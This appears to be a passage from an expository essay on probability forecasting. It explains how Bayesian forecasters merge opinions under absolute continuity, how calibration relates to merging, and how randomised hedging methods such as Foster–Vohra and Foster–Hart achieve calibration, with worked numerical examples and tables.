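The *total variation distance* measures how much the two forecasters disagree after *n* days. It is the largest difference between their conditional probabilities for any event that concerns the remaining days, such as "rain tomorrow" or "rain on exactly half of all days in the long run". It is 0 if the forecasters agree about everything, and 1 if one of them is certain of something that the other considers impossible.

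The theorem is that if *Q* is absolutely continuous with respect to *P*, then *Q* gives probability one to this distance going to zero. If *P* is also absolutely continuous with respect to *Q*, both forecasters are certain that they will come to agree.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an open lecture for economists, proves this with the *likelihood ratio Z*, the probability that *Q* gave to the outcomes so far divided by the probability that *P* gave to them. *Z* starts at 1. If the next day's probability of rain is *f* under *P* and *q* under *Q*, rain multiplies *Z* by *q*/*f* and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*). Under *P*, the expected multiplier is

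*f* × *q*/*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*) = 1,

so *Z* is a martingale. A martingale that never falls below zero converges, so *P* gives probability one to *Z* settling at a finite limit. By absolute continuity, *Q* does too. *Q* also gives probability one to the limit being above zero, because it gives little probability to outcomes that are far less likely under *Q* than under *P*.

Now suppose that *Z* has almost stopped moving, and take any continuation of the record, such as "wet, dry, dry". *Q*'s conditional probability for it, divided by *P*'s, equals the value of *Z* after those three days divided by its value today. That quotient is close to 1, so the two forecasters give the continuation nearly the same probability. The exact formula for the distance after *n* days is

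*d*ₙ = E(|*Z*∞ − *Z*ₙ|) / 2*Z*ₙ,

where *Z*∞ is the limit and E is the expected value under *P* given the first *n* outcomes. The denominator tends to a positive number, so the proof only has to show that the numerator vanishes. If *Z* could never exceed some cap, this would follow directly from its convergence. For the general case, the proof splits the limit into the part below a high cap and the excess above it, then raises the cap until the excess no longer matters.

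Suppose that *Q* treats a coin as fair, while *P* gives a quarter of its probability to a fair coin and three quarters to a coin that lands heads one time in three. *P*'s first forecast of heads is 37.5 percent. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, its forecast is 49.9 percent, and *Z* has risen from 1 to 3.97. If the coin is fair, *Z* converges to 4. It can't exceed 4 because *P* always gives the outcomes at least a quarter of the probability that *Q* gives them.

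Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the same theorem by having the forecasters bet against each other. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain and the other gives 60. The one who says 60 receives $9 from the other if it rains and pays the other $11 if it stays dry. Each expects to gain a dollar. If they disagree by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, they can make infinitely many such bets, settling each before making the next. By a law of large numbers, each is then certain of winning a dollar per bet on average. One of them therefore gives probability one to an event to which the other gives probability zero, which absolute continuity forbids.

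### How agreement with the truth produces calibration

Now let *Q* be the process that produces the weather, so that *q*ᵢ is the true chance of rain on day *i* given everything that happened before. The forecaster has prior *P* and announces *f*ᵢ. If the true process is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, then with true probability one the gap between *f*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ goes to zero. Calibration follows from splitting each forecast error into two parts:

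*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) + (*q*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

The first part averages out to zero on any infinite selection of days that a critic makes in advance, by the Pratt–Dawid theorem applied to the true probabilities. The second part goes to zero because the forecaster's probabilities merge with the true ones. The forecaster will therefore actually be calibrated on every selection that the theorem allows.

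The rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) failed in the city where each day's weather depends on the day before because the rule's prior excludes such cities. Under the prior, the long-run frequency of rain is, with probability one, the same after wet days as after dry days, whereas under the true process it is, with probability one, 80 percent after wet days and 20 percent after dry days.

Absolute continuity is sufficient for calibration but not necessary, because a constant forecast at the base rate can pass the ordinary calibration test even when the true chance of rain varies from day to day. The theorem describes a forecaster who gets each day's chance right and therefore also discriminates between days as well as the past record allows.

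### The whole future and the next outcome

Blackwell and Dubins require agreement about every future event, including events that no finite record can settle. This is more than a user of daily forecasts needs. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.65, and after *r* heads in *n* tosses a forecaster gives heads a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Its forecasts for the next toss converge to 65 percent. But its prior spreads probability smoothly over all possible biases, so after any finite number of tosses it still gives probability zero to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65. The true process gives that event probability one, so the distance between the two distributions stays at 1.

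QuantEcon simulates two forecasters who watch such a coin, one starting with a forecast of 11 percent for heads and the other with 89 percent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but they still give probabilities 23 points apart to some event about the longer future. Another simulation uses 80 coins drawn at random from the first forecaster's prior. The largest gap between the two forecasters' probabilities for any event about the longer future averages 49 points after 500 tosses and 30 points after 2,000, when their forecasts for the next toss are only a third of a point apart. The two forecasters eventually agree about the whole future because their priors rule out the same events. But if the coin has a fixed bias, neither ever comes to agree with the true probabilities about the whole future.

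Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer distinguished the two kinds of agreement in 1994. In *weak merging*, forecasts converge for the next outcome and for any fixed number of outcomes ahead. They also proved the converse of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, that merging about the whole future requires absolute continuity. Weak merging can occur without it. In 1996 Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky relaxed the requirement further with *almost weak merging*, in which forecasts for the near future must become accurate only on a set of days whose share of the record tends to 100 percent. They showed that this happens in many cases without absolute continuity, for instance when the prior spreads its probability suitably around the truth.

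Calibration for next-day forecasts requires only these weaker kinds of merging. Almost weak merging is enough if a critic's selection always includes at least some fixed share of the days, because the exceptional days become a negligible part of the selection. A critic who tests only increasingly rare days, such as the 10th, 100th and 1,000th, could pick out the exceptions, so the forecaster needs weak merging to be calibrated on those selections too.

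### A bound on the total error

The theorem gives no date by which the forecasts will be close, but a stronger assumption limits the total error. Suppose the prior gives weight *w* to the true process *Q*, so that *P* = *wQ* + (1 − *w*)*R* for some other distribution *R*. Then *P* gives any outcomes at least *w* times the probability that *Q* does, so *Z* cannot exceed 1/*w*, nor its logarithm ln(1/*w*).

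Each day adds to the logarithm of *Z*. Under the true process, the expected addition on day *i* is

*D*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ) + (1 − *q*ᵢ) ln((1 − *q*ᵢ)/(1 − *f*ᵢ)).

This is the *divergence* of the forecast from the true probability. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The expected logarithm of *Z* after *n* days is the sum of the expected daily divergences, so that sum is at most ln(1/*w*), however long the record is.

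The inequality *D*ᵢ ≥ 2(*q*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)² converts this into percentage points. Both sides are zero at *f*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ. As *f*ᵢ moves away from *q*ᵢ, the left side grows at the rate |*f*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|/(*f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ)) and the right side at 4|*f*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|. Since *f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ) is at most 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast as the right. The expected sum of squared gaps is therefore at most ½ ln(1/*w*).

For *w* = 1/1000, the bound on the divergence is 6.91 and the sum of squared gaps is at most about 3.45. A day with a gap above 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such days is at most about 345, however long the record runs.

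| Prior weight on the truth | Total divergence, at most | Sum of squared gaps, at most | Expected days with a gap above 10 points, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 345 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.82 | 6.91 | 691 |

Lowering the weight *w* that a forecaster gives the truth from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound, so thinking the truth unlikely does little harm as long as the forecaster does not exclude it. The bound also limits how much worse the forecaster's Brier score can be. Announcing *f* when the true probability is *q* adds (*q* − *f*)² to the expected score, so over 1,000 days a forecaster with *w* = 1/1000 has an expected average score at most 0.0035 worse than that of someone who knows the true probabilities.

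The bound limits the number of bad days but not when they come. Suppose a forecaster's prior gives weight 999/1000 to a fair coin and 1/1000 to a coin that is fair for 10,000 tosses and then lands heads nine times in ten. If the second description is true, the forecaster makes almost perfect forecasts for the first 10,000 tosses, but those tosses give no evidence about what follows. It then gives heads a probability of about 50 percent when the true probability is 90 percent, and it needs roughly 19 more tosses before the two descriptions look equally credible. Its total error stays within the bound, but a user who began to rely on it at toss 10,001 would have met all of that error at once.

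A prior that gives no weight to any single bias can still have a useful bound. For a coin with any fixed bias, the rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) gives the first *n* outcomes at least 1/(*n* + 1) of their true probability, because it spreads its probability equally over the *n* + 1 possible counts of heads. The total expected divergence over *n* tosses is therefore at most ln(*n* + 1), which is again 6.91 for 1,000 tosses. This bound grows with the record, but so slowly that the average squared gap, at most ln(*n* + 1)/(2*n*), still goes to zero. The forecaster of the 0.65 coin can therefore be wrong about the long-run frequency forever and still give good forecasts for every next toss.

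### What records show when forecasters disagree

An outside judge sees only forecasts and outcomes, not the true probabilities or the weight that a prior gave them. *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* (Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1999) proves that notions of merging with the truth are equivalent to notions of calibration. For next-day forecasts, one direction follows from the previous section's argument that two calibrated forecasters cannot keep disagreeing, with the true probabilities in place of the second forecaster. If a forecaster passes calibration tests on every selection of days, including the days when the true probability exceeds the forecast by at least 5 percentage points, the forecasts must converge to the true probabilities. Conversely, a forecaster whose forecasts converge to the true probabilities passes every test, by the earlier split into two errors.

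The equivalence guarantees that if a forecaster keeps being wrong, some selection of days reveals the error. But making that selection requires knowing the true probabilities, and a judge who knew them would not need the forecaster.

Dawid's 1985 result compares a forecaster with a second forecaster instead of with the unknown truth. It requires forecasters to pass all calibration tests that a computer program could carry out. There are only countably many programs, so a coherent forecaster that is certain of passing each test is also certain of passing them all. Without a restriction like this, no forecaster could pass, because for any sequence with infinitely many dry days, some rule selects exactly those days. If programs also generate both sets of forecasts, then a program can select the days on which the first forecast exceeds the second by 5 points. By the same argument, two such forecasters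 who pass every computable test on the same outcomes must therefore agree in the limit. Dawid calls this Jeffreys's law, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, calls Dawid's notion of merging "rather weak" and strengthens it with bets. Each of the two forecasters faces a sceptic who starts with one dollar, bets at odds the forecaster considers fair, and may never go into debt. A sceptic who multiplies the dollar many times over discredits the forecaster, because by the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance that the sceptic's capital ever reaches *c* dollars is at most 1/*c*. Vovk shows that the two sceptics can coordinate their bets so that the product of their capitals grows whenever the forecasters disagree, whatever the outcomes.

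Suppose that one forecaster says 50 percent every day and the other 60 percent, for 1,000 days. The sceptics bet as follows.

| Outcome | Capital of the sceptic betting against 50% | Capital of the sceptic betting against 60% | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | × 1.101 | × 0.918 | × 1.0102 |
| Dry | × 0.899 | × 1.124 | × 1.0102 |

Each bet is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, since 0.5 × 1.101 + 0.5 × 0.899 = 1 and 0.6 × 0.918 + 0.4 × 1.124 = 1. The product of the two sceptics' money grows by the same factor each day whether or not it rains, and after 1,000 days it is about 25,700. At least one sceptic must then have 160 dollars or more. If it rains on 500 of the days, the sceptic betting against 60 percent ends with over four million dollars. If it rains on 550, the sceptics end with about 150 and 170 dollars, which is evidence against both forecasters.

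Vovk's asymptotic version can also detect disagreements that shrink. Both forecasters can pass only if the sum of the daily divergences between them is finite. If their forecasts are near 50 percent and the gap between them shrinks only like 1/√*n*, the sum is infinite, so they can't both pass. Dawid's criterion would allow this gap because it goes to zero.

The judge needs no theory of the weather and no access to either forecaster's prior. If two forecasters disagree for long enough, the outcomes must discredit at least one of them, and she can choose the bets before seeing the outcomes. This is a stronger objection to Seidenfeld's conclusion than the argument about limits, because it applies to a finite record. However, a forecaster who is not discredited may still be wrong, since the bets test each forecaster only where the two differ.

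Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. In the city where rain follows rain 80 percent of the time, QuantEcon's two forecasters would start 78 points apart, approach each other as the record grew, and both settle near 50 percent. Neither prior accounts for the order of the days, so a judge who took their convergence as a sign of accuracy would be off by 30 points on every day after rain. Before relying on agreement, she needs to know whether the forecasters could have made the same mistake. It is a separate question whether a test can catch a single forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, since there may be no informed rival for comparison.

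### Priors that exclude the truth

Miller and Sanchirico describe absolute continuity as a demand for agreement about every statistic that converges. Any average or pattern that settles to a particular value with probability one under *P* must settle to the same value under *Q*. They argue that this condition seems like simple open-mindedness because of finite cases, where a forecaster can avoid excluding anything by giving every possibility some probability. No prior can do this for endless sequences of wet and dry days, because there are uncountably many of them. Even the seemingly neutral prior that makes all sequences of each length equally likely gives zero probability to every long-run rain frequency except one half.

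Miller and Sanchirico also describe a prior as a tree that branches into rain and dry weather at each point, with a probability of rain attached to each point. Bayes's theorem only converts between these probabilities and the probabilities of whole sequences. If two people fill in their trees independently, their numbers need not match far along the branches, and seeing the same weather only moves both people to the same place in their trees. Their forecasts would be guaranteed to merge if everyone were restricted to a common countable list of possible sequences, each with positive probability. But the forecasters would have to agree on the list at the start, and Miller and Sanchirico object that forecasters who agree on that much have already done most of the learning.

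Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, study the case where absolute continuity holds only in part. Any prior *P* splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to *Q*, with weight δ, and a part concentrated on events that have probability 0 under *Q*, with weight 1 − δ. If every finite record with positive probability under *P* also has positive probability under *Q*, then under *P* the two forecasters merge with probability δ, and the distance between them goes to 1 with probability 1 − δ. Any other result, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or oscillates, has probability 0 under *P*.

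For example, suppose prior *Q* assigns probability 1 to a coin being fair, while prior *P* assigns 70 percent to the coin being fair and 30 percent to it landing heads 60 percent of the time. The forecaster with prior *P* expects agreement with 70 percent probability and complete polarization with 30 percent. The forecaster with prior *Q* is certain that they will agree, because *P* assigns positive probability to every event that *Q* does. If the coin is biased, no further evidence will move *Q*'s forecasts from 50 percent.

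"Complete polarization" is milder here than in politics. The two forecasters are at distance 1 because they are certain of different long-run frequencies, but their forecasts for the next toss end up only 10 points apart. The forecaster using (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the 0.65 coin also makes excellent next-toss forecasts despite being at distance 1 from the truth. The result is therefore more troubling for people who hope that shared evidence will settle every theoretical dispute than for people who need calibrated daily forecasts.

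Shared evidence can also drive forecasts apart in the short run. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two people agree that a coin is fair but give probabilities of 10 and 90 percent to an unrelated event, such as a change of government. Both give 50 percent to the coin "matching" the event, meaning heads and a change of government or tails and no change. When the coin lands heads, one drops to 10 percent and the other rises to 90. Neither has reasoned badly, and they will agree again once the government question is settled. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible states in which the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.20 to 0.23 and the second reduces it to zero. A judge who sees two forecasters diverge after the same news cannot conclude from that alone that one of them is irrational.

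Nielsen and Stewart question the idea that rationality requires absolute continuity. They ask with respect to which distribution the requirement would hold, and point out that in large spaces no distribution gives positive probability to everything that other distributions allow. Absolute continuity is also a poor measure of how close two opinions are. It fails if one forecaster gives an event a probability of one in a million and another gives it zero, but it can still hold if they give it 99 percent and 1 percent.

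Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, looks for a condition that is easier to interpret. Her forecasters have priors that a computer program can calculate to any accuracy. A sequence is *algorithmically random* for such a prior if it has every statistical regularity that programs can check and that the prior gives probability one. For a fair coin, these include a long-run frequency of one half. She shows that if every sequence that is random for *P* is also random for *Q*, then *P* is absolutely continuous with respect to *Q*, so a forecaster with prior *Q* merges with one with prior *P*. This holds for several standard definitions of randomness, though not for the weakest she considers. Two such forecasters who expect the same regularities in the data will therefore come to agree. Because this condition is stricter than absolute continuity, it covers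 no new cases of agreement, but it helps explain what kind of shared belief produces agreement.

Forecasters must also agree on which outcomes occurred. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen consider people who revise the probability of the evidence without ever becoming certain of it, as they might after an unreliable report of rain. They extend merging to a panel made up of finitely many priors and all their weighted averages. Besides absolute continuity, they require that the members give the evidence the same revised probabilities at each stage and that these probabilities form a martingale. A panel that disagrees about whether it rained yesterday does not meet these conditions, however similar its priors are.

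### Whether certainty of convergence is arrogant

A Bayesian forecaster with a countably additive prior is certain that its probability for any hypothesis the outcomes eventually settle will converge to 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Belot argued in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this certainty is arrogant ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). According to Nielsen and Stewart, he objects that the convergence theorems rule out a "reasonable epistemological modesty".

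His argument again uses the topological sense of "typical", in which a property is typical of sequences if one player of an alternating game can guarantee it. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that rain will eventually stop for good. If that hypothesis is true, the forecaster gives probability 1/2ᵏ to day *k* being the last on which rain can fall, and treats each day until then as the toss of a fair coin. If it is false, the forecaster expects fair tosses forever. After a dry spell ten days longer than the whole record before it, the forecaster is more than 99.9 percent sure that the rain has stopped. One wet day then brings the probability back to nearly zero. A player who adds such a dry spell and then a wet day at every turn can make the forecaster's opinion swing forever. On a typical sequence, this forecaster therefore never learns the truth, although its prior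 gives probability one to learning it.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the charge depends on countable additivity. Bayesians who do not think rationality requires this rule can allow a forecaster to doubt its own convergence, even to an extreme degree. The reply is correct, but without countable additivity, the theorem that made convergence certain no longer holds. A forecaster whose prior is only finitely additive can be modest because it has less reason to expect its long-run forecasts to become accurate.

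In 2015, Brian Weatherson accepted Belot's argument against people whose opinion is a single prior, but denied that it carries over neatly to people whose opinion is a set of priors. He took this as a reason to prefer sets. Each prior in a set may assign probability 1 to its own convergence without assigning probability 1 to the convergence of the others, so the person need not be certain that her opinion as a whole will settle. But if the priors meet the conditions for merging that Stewart and Nielsen describe, she is again certain that it will.

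Jessi Cisewski and four co-authors, including Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, criticised the topological standard in 2018. A typical sequence has no long-run frequency of rain, so a forecaster who gave typical sets of sequences probability one would have to be certain that the frequency never settles. That is at least as extreme as the certainty that Belot criticises. They proposed testing modesty instead by whether forecasters who disagree would respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart ask which priors allow this and how much evidence it takes, since consensus about the whole future again depends on absolute continuity.

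The objection to the topological standard is persuasive, but it does not make a forecaster's certainty any more useful to someone else. Users do better to ask which possibilities the prior gives some weight. A forecaster can replace its prior with a mixture that gives a rival's prior a weight of 1/1000 and its own prior the rest. If the rival's prior describes the true process, the expected sum of squared gaps is at most 3.45, by the bound above. If the forecaster's own prior was right, the corresponding bound is ½ ln(1000/999), or about 0.0005, so the forecaster loses almost no accuracy by using the mixture. This makes it modest towards any rival whose prior someone has written down, but does not protect it against a process that nobody has thought of.

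## How a forecaster with no knowledge can be calibrated

A forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, even if it knows nothing about how the outcomes arise. It therefore doesn't need a prior that allows for the true process. The randomness is necessary because any fixed rule for turning past outcomes into a forecast fails on some sequences.

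### Why no fixed rule works

Oakes proved the negative result in a one-page note. For any coherent forecaster that gives rain a probability of *x* on a given day, Oakes sets the actual chance of rain that day at *x* + 1/2 if *x* is at most 1/2, and at 1 − *x* if *x* is above 1/2. When the forecast is 30 percent, it rains 80 percent of the time, and when the forecast is 90 percent, it rains 10 percent of the time. The actual chance never equals *x*, so at any forecast value that keeps recurring, the frequency of rain converges to a number other than *x*.

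A forecaster who always said 51 percent would do quite well under this process, since it would rain 49 percent of the time. Dawid's simpler construction prevents this. It rains if the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast differs by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it is given. Here is what happens to the rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) from the earlier sections.

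| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 = 50% | Dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 = 33% | Rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 2/4 = 50% | Dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 = 40% | Rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 3/6 = 50% | Dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 = 43% | Rain |

The pattern continues forever, with no rain on the days given 50 percent and rain on all the others. The rule fixes each forecast from past outcomes, so anyone could write out in advance the sequence on which it fails, and the weather doesn't have to react to the forecasts. Here the sequence alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster that looked for alternation would handle this sequence well, but it would fail in the same way on some other sequence.

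### The Foster–Vohra theorem

In both constructions, the weather depends on that day's forecast. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated despite such constructions by drawing its forecast at random, for example by announcing 70 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3. Someone who knows the method can then work out how likely each forecast is, but can't tell in advance which one will be drawn.

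In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) restate and prove a slightly weaker form of the theorem. A randomised forecasting rule exists whose calibration error, for every sequence of outcomes and every margin ε, is below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε once the record is long enough. The error is the average squared gap in Murphy's decomposition. The probability comes only from the forecaster's own random draws, so the theorem requires no assumptions about the weather, which may even depend on past forecasts. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the result took seven years to reach print, after many journal editors rejected it, saying it could not be true.

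### Hart's proof

Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995, at a lecture that Foster gave in Jerusalem. He treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, the rainmaker, who chooses the weather. The game lasts *T* days. Each day the rainmaker chooses rain or dry weather while the forecaster chooses one of *N* evenly spaced forecasts. With *N* = 10, these are 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. Both players remember everything that has happened. The forecaster wants to keep the average gap small, which is

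*K* = (1/*T*) Σ |*m*(*d*) − *d* × *n*(*d*)|,

where *n*(*d*) is the number of days with forecast *d*, *m*(*d*) is the number of those days on which it rained, and the sum runs over the *N* forecasts.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster can work out the probability of rain each day from the history and announce the nearest value on the grid. Rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to the average gap. The rest of the gap comes from chance, which, by the variance argument from the proof of Dawid's theorem, shifts the number of rainy days at forecast *d* by at most about ½√*n*(*d*) on average. The total over the grid is largest when the forecaster uses all *N* values equally often, and it then adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*) to the average gap. If *T* is at least *N*³, this is also at most 1/(2*N*), so the expected gap is at most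 1/*N*.

A real forecaster does not know the rainmaker's strategy. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of the rainmaker, including random ones, then it has a single random strategy that does equally well against all of them. Hart points out that this kind of inference usually fails. For example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. It works here because the players can randomise and there are finitely many days, forecasts and kinds of weather.

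With ten forecast values, 1,000 days are enough to bring the expected average gap down to 10 percentage points, whatever the weather. Reducing the gap to one point takes 100 values and a million days. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but does not specify it.

### Mixing two neighbouring forecasts

A forecaster could easily counter the rain rule by tossing a coin each day and saying 49 percent on heads and 51 percent on tails. In the alternating weather of the table, about half the days in each group would then be wet, so each forecast would be off by only about one point. The rain rule fails because it depends on knowing which side of 50 percent the forecast is on, and the coin toss makes that unpredictable.

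The forecaster cannot always choose between two forecasts by tossing a fair coin, because the rainmaker could make every day dry, so the odds must depend on the record. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple way to set them. For each forecast value, the forecaster tracks the *excess*, which is the number of rainy days at that value minus the number the forecast implied. The forecaster then looks for two neighbouring values with too many rainy days at the lower one and too few at the higher one, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their excesses.

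Suppose it has rained on 6 more days than the forecasts implied when the forecaster said 49 percent, and on 3 fewer when the forecaster said 51 percent. To keep the sum of the squared excesses from growing much, the forecaster now announces 49 percent with probability 1/3 and 51 percent with probability 2/3. The table shows how that sum changes, leaving out a term of less than 1 a day that becomes negligible in a long record.

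| Weather | Change if the forecast is 49% | Change if the forecast is 51% | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +6.12 | −2.94 | +0.08 |
| Dry | −5.88 | +3.06 | +0.08 |

The expected change is the same in both rows, so the rainmaker gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The remaining 0.08 comes from the distance between the two forecasts, and a finer grid makes it smaller.

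If some value has an excess of exactly zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise, a suitable pair always exists, because the excess can't be negative at 0 percent, where any rain is more than forecast, or positive at 100 percent. If every day is dry, the excess turns negative at each value above 0 percent that the forecaster tries, so the forecaster ends up announcing 0 percent every day.

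The method does not involve looking for patterns in the weather. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting" because it only offsets old errors with new ones.

The rainmaker may know the method, the whole record and even the odds for today's draw, but must not know the result of that draw until the outcome is fixed. Rain meets this condition because forecasts don't affect it. An election might not, if voters see the forecast first and it affects how they vote.

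### How fast the error can fall

Researchers usually measure the total error, which is *T* times the average gap *K*. By Hart's bound, this total grows no faster than *T* to the power 2/3. For over two decades nobody improved on that exponent or on the lower bound of 1/2, which comes from tossing a fair coin every day. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to 0.528 in 2021. *Breaking the T²ᐟ³ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 0.54389 and proved that some exponent below 2/3 is achievable. The 0.54389 bound holds even if the rainmaker ignores the forecaster's past forecasts.

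Both results come from a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented and Dagan and colleagues modified. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The other may erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, then writes a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs to survive, and the second wants few. Each cell corresponds to a forecast value, and a plus means that it has rained more often than that value predicted on the days it was announced. If today's chance of rain is lower than that value, the forecaster can announce the value and expect to reduce the excess, which is why the second player can erase pluses to the right of the chosen cell. Dagan and colleagues showed that the second player can always keep the number of surviving signs well below the number of cells, and that this strategy leads to a better forecaster.

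They did not give a number for the improved exponent, but *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T²ᐟ³* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gives 0.662942288. The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663. Ignoring unknown constant factors, reducing the average gap to one percentage point would take about 24,000 days at the lower end of this range and 860,000 at the upper end. The improvement on 2/3 matters mainly to theorists, since it would reduce the bound by only about 5 percent after a million days. The minimax argument also gives no practical way to compute the forecasts, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T²ᐟ³⁻ᵋ) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm.

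### Relaxed notions of calibration

Part of the difficulty is that calibration error is calculated separately for each forecast value. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) consider a record in which half the days are wet and every forecast is 50 percent, so the calibration error is zero. If the forecaster shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount, every day forms its own group and the error becomes very large, although no user would notice the change.

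*Smooth calibration* removes this sensitivity by treating nearby forecasts alike. With *f*ᵢ for the forecast and *y*ᵢ for the outcome as before, the smooth calibration error is the largest value of

Σ *w*(*f*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

over all weightings *w* that stay between −1 and 1 and never differ between two forecasts by more than the forecasts themselves do. In the alternating weather of the table, the rule (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) has a total ordinary error of about 500 after 1,000 days, or 50 points a day. Its total smooth error is at most about 2.3, because its forecasts on wet days soon come so close to 50 percent that they get almost the same weight as those on dry days.

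The relaxation also removes the need for randomness. When the weights change gradually with the forecast, so does the weighted excess. The excess is never negative at 0 percent or positive at 100 percent, so it must be zero at some forecast in that range, and the forecaster can announce that value. Foster and Hart (2018) showed in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that such deterministic rules guarantee smooth calibration even if the rainmaker learns each forecast before choosing the weather.

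The error also falls faster. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave a fixed rule in 2025 whose forecasts would become perfectly calibrated if changed by a total of at most 2√*T* + 1. Over 10,000 days that is an average of about two percentage points a day. Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on the √*T* rate for smooth calibration. A fair coin is not enough to prove this, because a forecaster facing one can cancel past errors by shifting its forecasts slightly, which adds little new error. In their construction, the rainmaker instead raises the chance of rain whenever it has rained more than forecast. To cancel the excess, the forecaster must then forecast above this raised chance, and these errors add up.

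*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the forecaster does not know what its users want. A forecaster's *regret* under a scoring rule is its total score minus the total it would have got by announcing the base rate every day. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. If this error is small compared with the length of the record, every user does at least about as well by acting on the forecasts as by acting on the base rate. The paper gives a randomised method that keeps the expected error to the order of √*T*.

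Calibration implies U-calibration, but the reverse does not hold. The forecaster from the first section who says 75 percent on wet days and 25 percent on dry days is miscalibrated, yet no user would do better with a constant forecast of 50 percent. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 60 percent gets wet every other day with the constant forecast and never with the miscalibrated one. But users of a U-calibrated forecaster cannot assume that it rains on 75 percent of the days with a 75 percent forecast.

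### Correcting another forecaster as the record grows

Calibrating a forecast by hedging alone would discard whatever the forecaster knows about the weather. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show how to remove another forecaster's calibration error while keeping its discrimination. Their method recalibrates each day's forecast by replacing it with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast.

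The forecaster in the first section said 90 percent on ten days, and rain fell on seven of them. Suppose the order was rain, rain, dry, repeated three times, then one more day of rain, and that the same ten days keep repeating. The corrector copies the 90 percent on the first day and uses the past frequency of rain after that.

| Days at 90% | Brier score of the original | Brier score of the corrected forecasts | Brier score of a constant 70% |
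|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.210 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.210 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.221 | 0.210 |

At first the correction makes the score worse, because two wet days lead the corrector to announce 100 percent just before a dry one. By day 20 the corrected score is better than the original, and it then approaches the score of someone who knew the 70 percent from the start. Foster and Hart prove that, for any weather and any original forecasts, the corrected score after *t* days exceeds the original score minus its calibration error by at most *B*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*, where *B* is the number of different forecast values. With 11 values, this limit is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for short records.

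The corrected forecasts may be miscalibrated, since they keep changing and the same number may rarely recur. Foster and Hart solve this by adding hedging, which gives a randomised method that is calibrated and also beats the original. The corrector can improve on several forecasters at once by grouping days by the combination of their forecasts. However, three forecasters with 11 possible values each produce 1,331 combinations, and the corrector needs a separate history for each. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) proves that any method needs on the order of 1/ε³ days to bring the calibration error down to ε while adding at most ε² to the squared-error score. When ε is five percentage points, 1/ε³ is 8,000.

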